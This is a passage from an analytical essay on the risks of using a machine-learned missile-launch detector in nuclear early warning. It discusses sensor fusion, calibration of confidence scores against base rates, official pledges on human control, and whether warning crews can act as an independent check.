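Routine missile launches could strengthen the crew's trust in the detector. Hayes reports that a quiet shift at the Colorado base that processes the satellite data typically involves six to 20 missiles. If the detector identified them all correctly, its crew would see it succeed thousands of times a year. This would be good evidence that it can recognise a launch, but not that its next report of an attack is true, because attacks are so much rarer than launches.

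### How a learned detector changes the check

In June 1980, duty officers could compare the computer's warning messages with the sensor indications on the same boards. According to the Department of Defense memo, they suspected a false alarm from the beginning because there were no sensor indications. A learned detector could make this comparison harder or impossible.

Warning software could feed satellite and radar data into the same model, which is called data fusion. A faint heat signal and a faint radar track might each be too weak to report, but together they could reveal a missile. However, the crew may no longer see when the sensors disagree. If a very bright spot on the satellite image outweighed an empty radar screen in the model's calculation, the crew would see only "launch" and a score of 0.9.

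Checking the radar separately would then help less than it appears to, because the detector has already used the radar data. A crew who treated the radar as fresh evidence would count it twice. Unless the crew kept a separate radar feed, fusion would also break the nuclear industry's rule that a person who backs up failed software needs displays that do not depend on that software.

A learned detector could also remove the other two clues of June 1980. The command posts saw different numbers because the faulty computer inserted 2s at random, but a single detector supplying every post would give them all the same false report. Brown's temporary repair had the same drawback, because it moved NORAD to a backup computer that sent identical information to every command centre. The numbers in 1980 also made no sense as an attack. A detector trained on launches reports things that resemble launches,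 so its false reports are more likely to look plausible.

Hart and Goldwater explained that satellites in 1980 already recognised missiles by comparing their heat signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles. An unfamiliar missile was therefore a problem for the older system too.

Experts disagree about how much warning systems use AI today. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a workshop held that February, reports that the United States already uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres and is probably exploring machine learning. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the workshop counted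 older programs with hand-written rules as AI.

Workshop participants concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the output. That conclusion fits a detector whose report could lead to a briefing for the president within ten minutes. The participants also listed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, which is hard to defend for such a detector, though it may be fair for a program that only converts data from one format to another.

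Crews have to report no, medium or high confidence within about three minutes. If the screen shows the detector's confidence score as 0.9, "high" is the obvious answer, and a crew could give it without opening the image. Commanders would then receive the detector's judgement in the crew's name and might take it as independent confirmation of the score.

The score may also overstate the chance of a launch. Suppose engineers calibrated it on test images in which half the bright spots were launches, so that 90% of the test images scoring 0.9 showed a launch. If only one in 1,000 bright spots in actual use is a launch, an image with the same score shows a launch less than 1% of the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true proportion of launches, but nobody knows it for surprise attacks.

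A better display would show the infrared images and the radar data separately, and the crew would report which sensors had detected the missile as well as how confident they were. Commanders could then distinguish between a high-confidence report based on a single satellite and one confirmed by radar. Leaving radar data out of the detector's model might make it worse at finding faint missiles, but the crew would have evidence that the detector had not already used.

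### What governments have promised

Most official statements are about the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, the White House reported that President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Shanahan describes the agreement as encouraging but nonbinding. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Congress's 2025 defence act and the UN resolution of December 2025 also keep nuclear decisions with people.

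An older statement comes closer to covering warning crews. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Judging whether a warning is real is surely critical to informing such a decision. The paper did not mention AI. The US State Department put similar words in a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

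None of these promises specifies what the people in control must be able to see or how long they must have to look at it, so a crew that copied the detector's score into its report would arguably comply with all of them.

### Which conditions for credit the crew meets

The civil standards suggest that a crew should count as a safeguard only if something prompts them to act, they have evidence that does not depend on the detector, they get it in time, and someone has shown that they use it correctly. The American process, as public sources describe it, meets these four conditions only partly.

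| Condition | False launch report | Missed launch |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to act | Met by the report itself | Met only if another sensor raises the alarm |
| Independent evidence | Met if radar covers the area and crews see its data separately | Met under the same conditions |
| Enough time | Not met at minute 4, but possibly met by minute 17 | Doubtful for launching land-based missiles, better for later retaliation |
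| Demonstrated performance | No published catch rates found | No published catch rates found |

The credit a crew can earn for catching a false launch report depends heavily on the stage of the process. At minute 4, they could earn it only if a second satellite with a different view helped them recognise the glint. Between minutes 10 and 17, they could use the radar to correct their first report, unless the president gives the order before the radar evidence arrives. Credit for this later check therefore depends on whether the president waits, as well as on the crew's skill.

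Crews met the first three conditions in November 1979 and June 1980, when they could compare the warning with the sensors. Those incidents do not show that crews would meet the fourth, because the example detector would make a different kind of mistake. The armed forces may have better evidence from exercises in which satellites report an attack that radars do not confirm. An analyst would need those results before claiming any particular reduction factor.

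If the launch were missed, a radar could raise the first alarm between minutes 10 and 15. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing begins eight minutes after the first detection. With the same delay, the briefing would begin between minutes 18 and 23, when the president would already have given the order had the launch been detected. There might not be time to launch the land-based missiles, though submarines could still retaliate. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

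The crew would also have to believe the radar while the satellite detector showed nothing. In 1979 and 1980, officers rightly rejected warnings because some of their sensors showed no missiles. A crew trained on those cases could easily reject this warning for the same reason.
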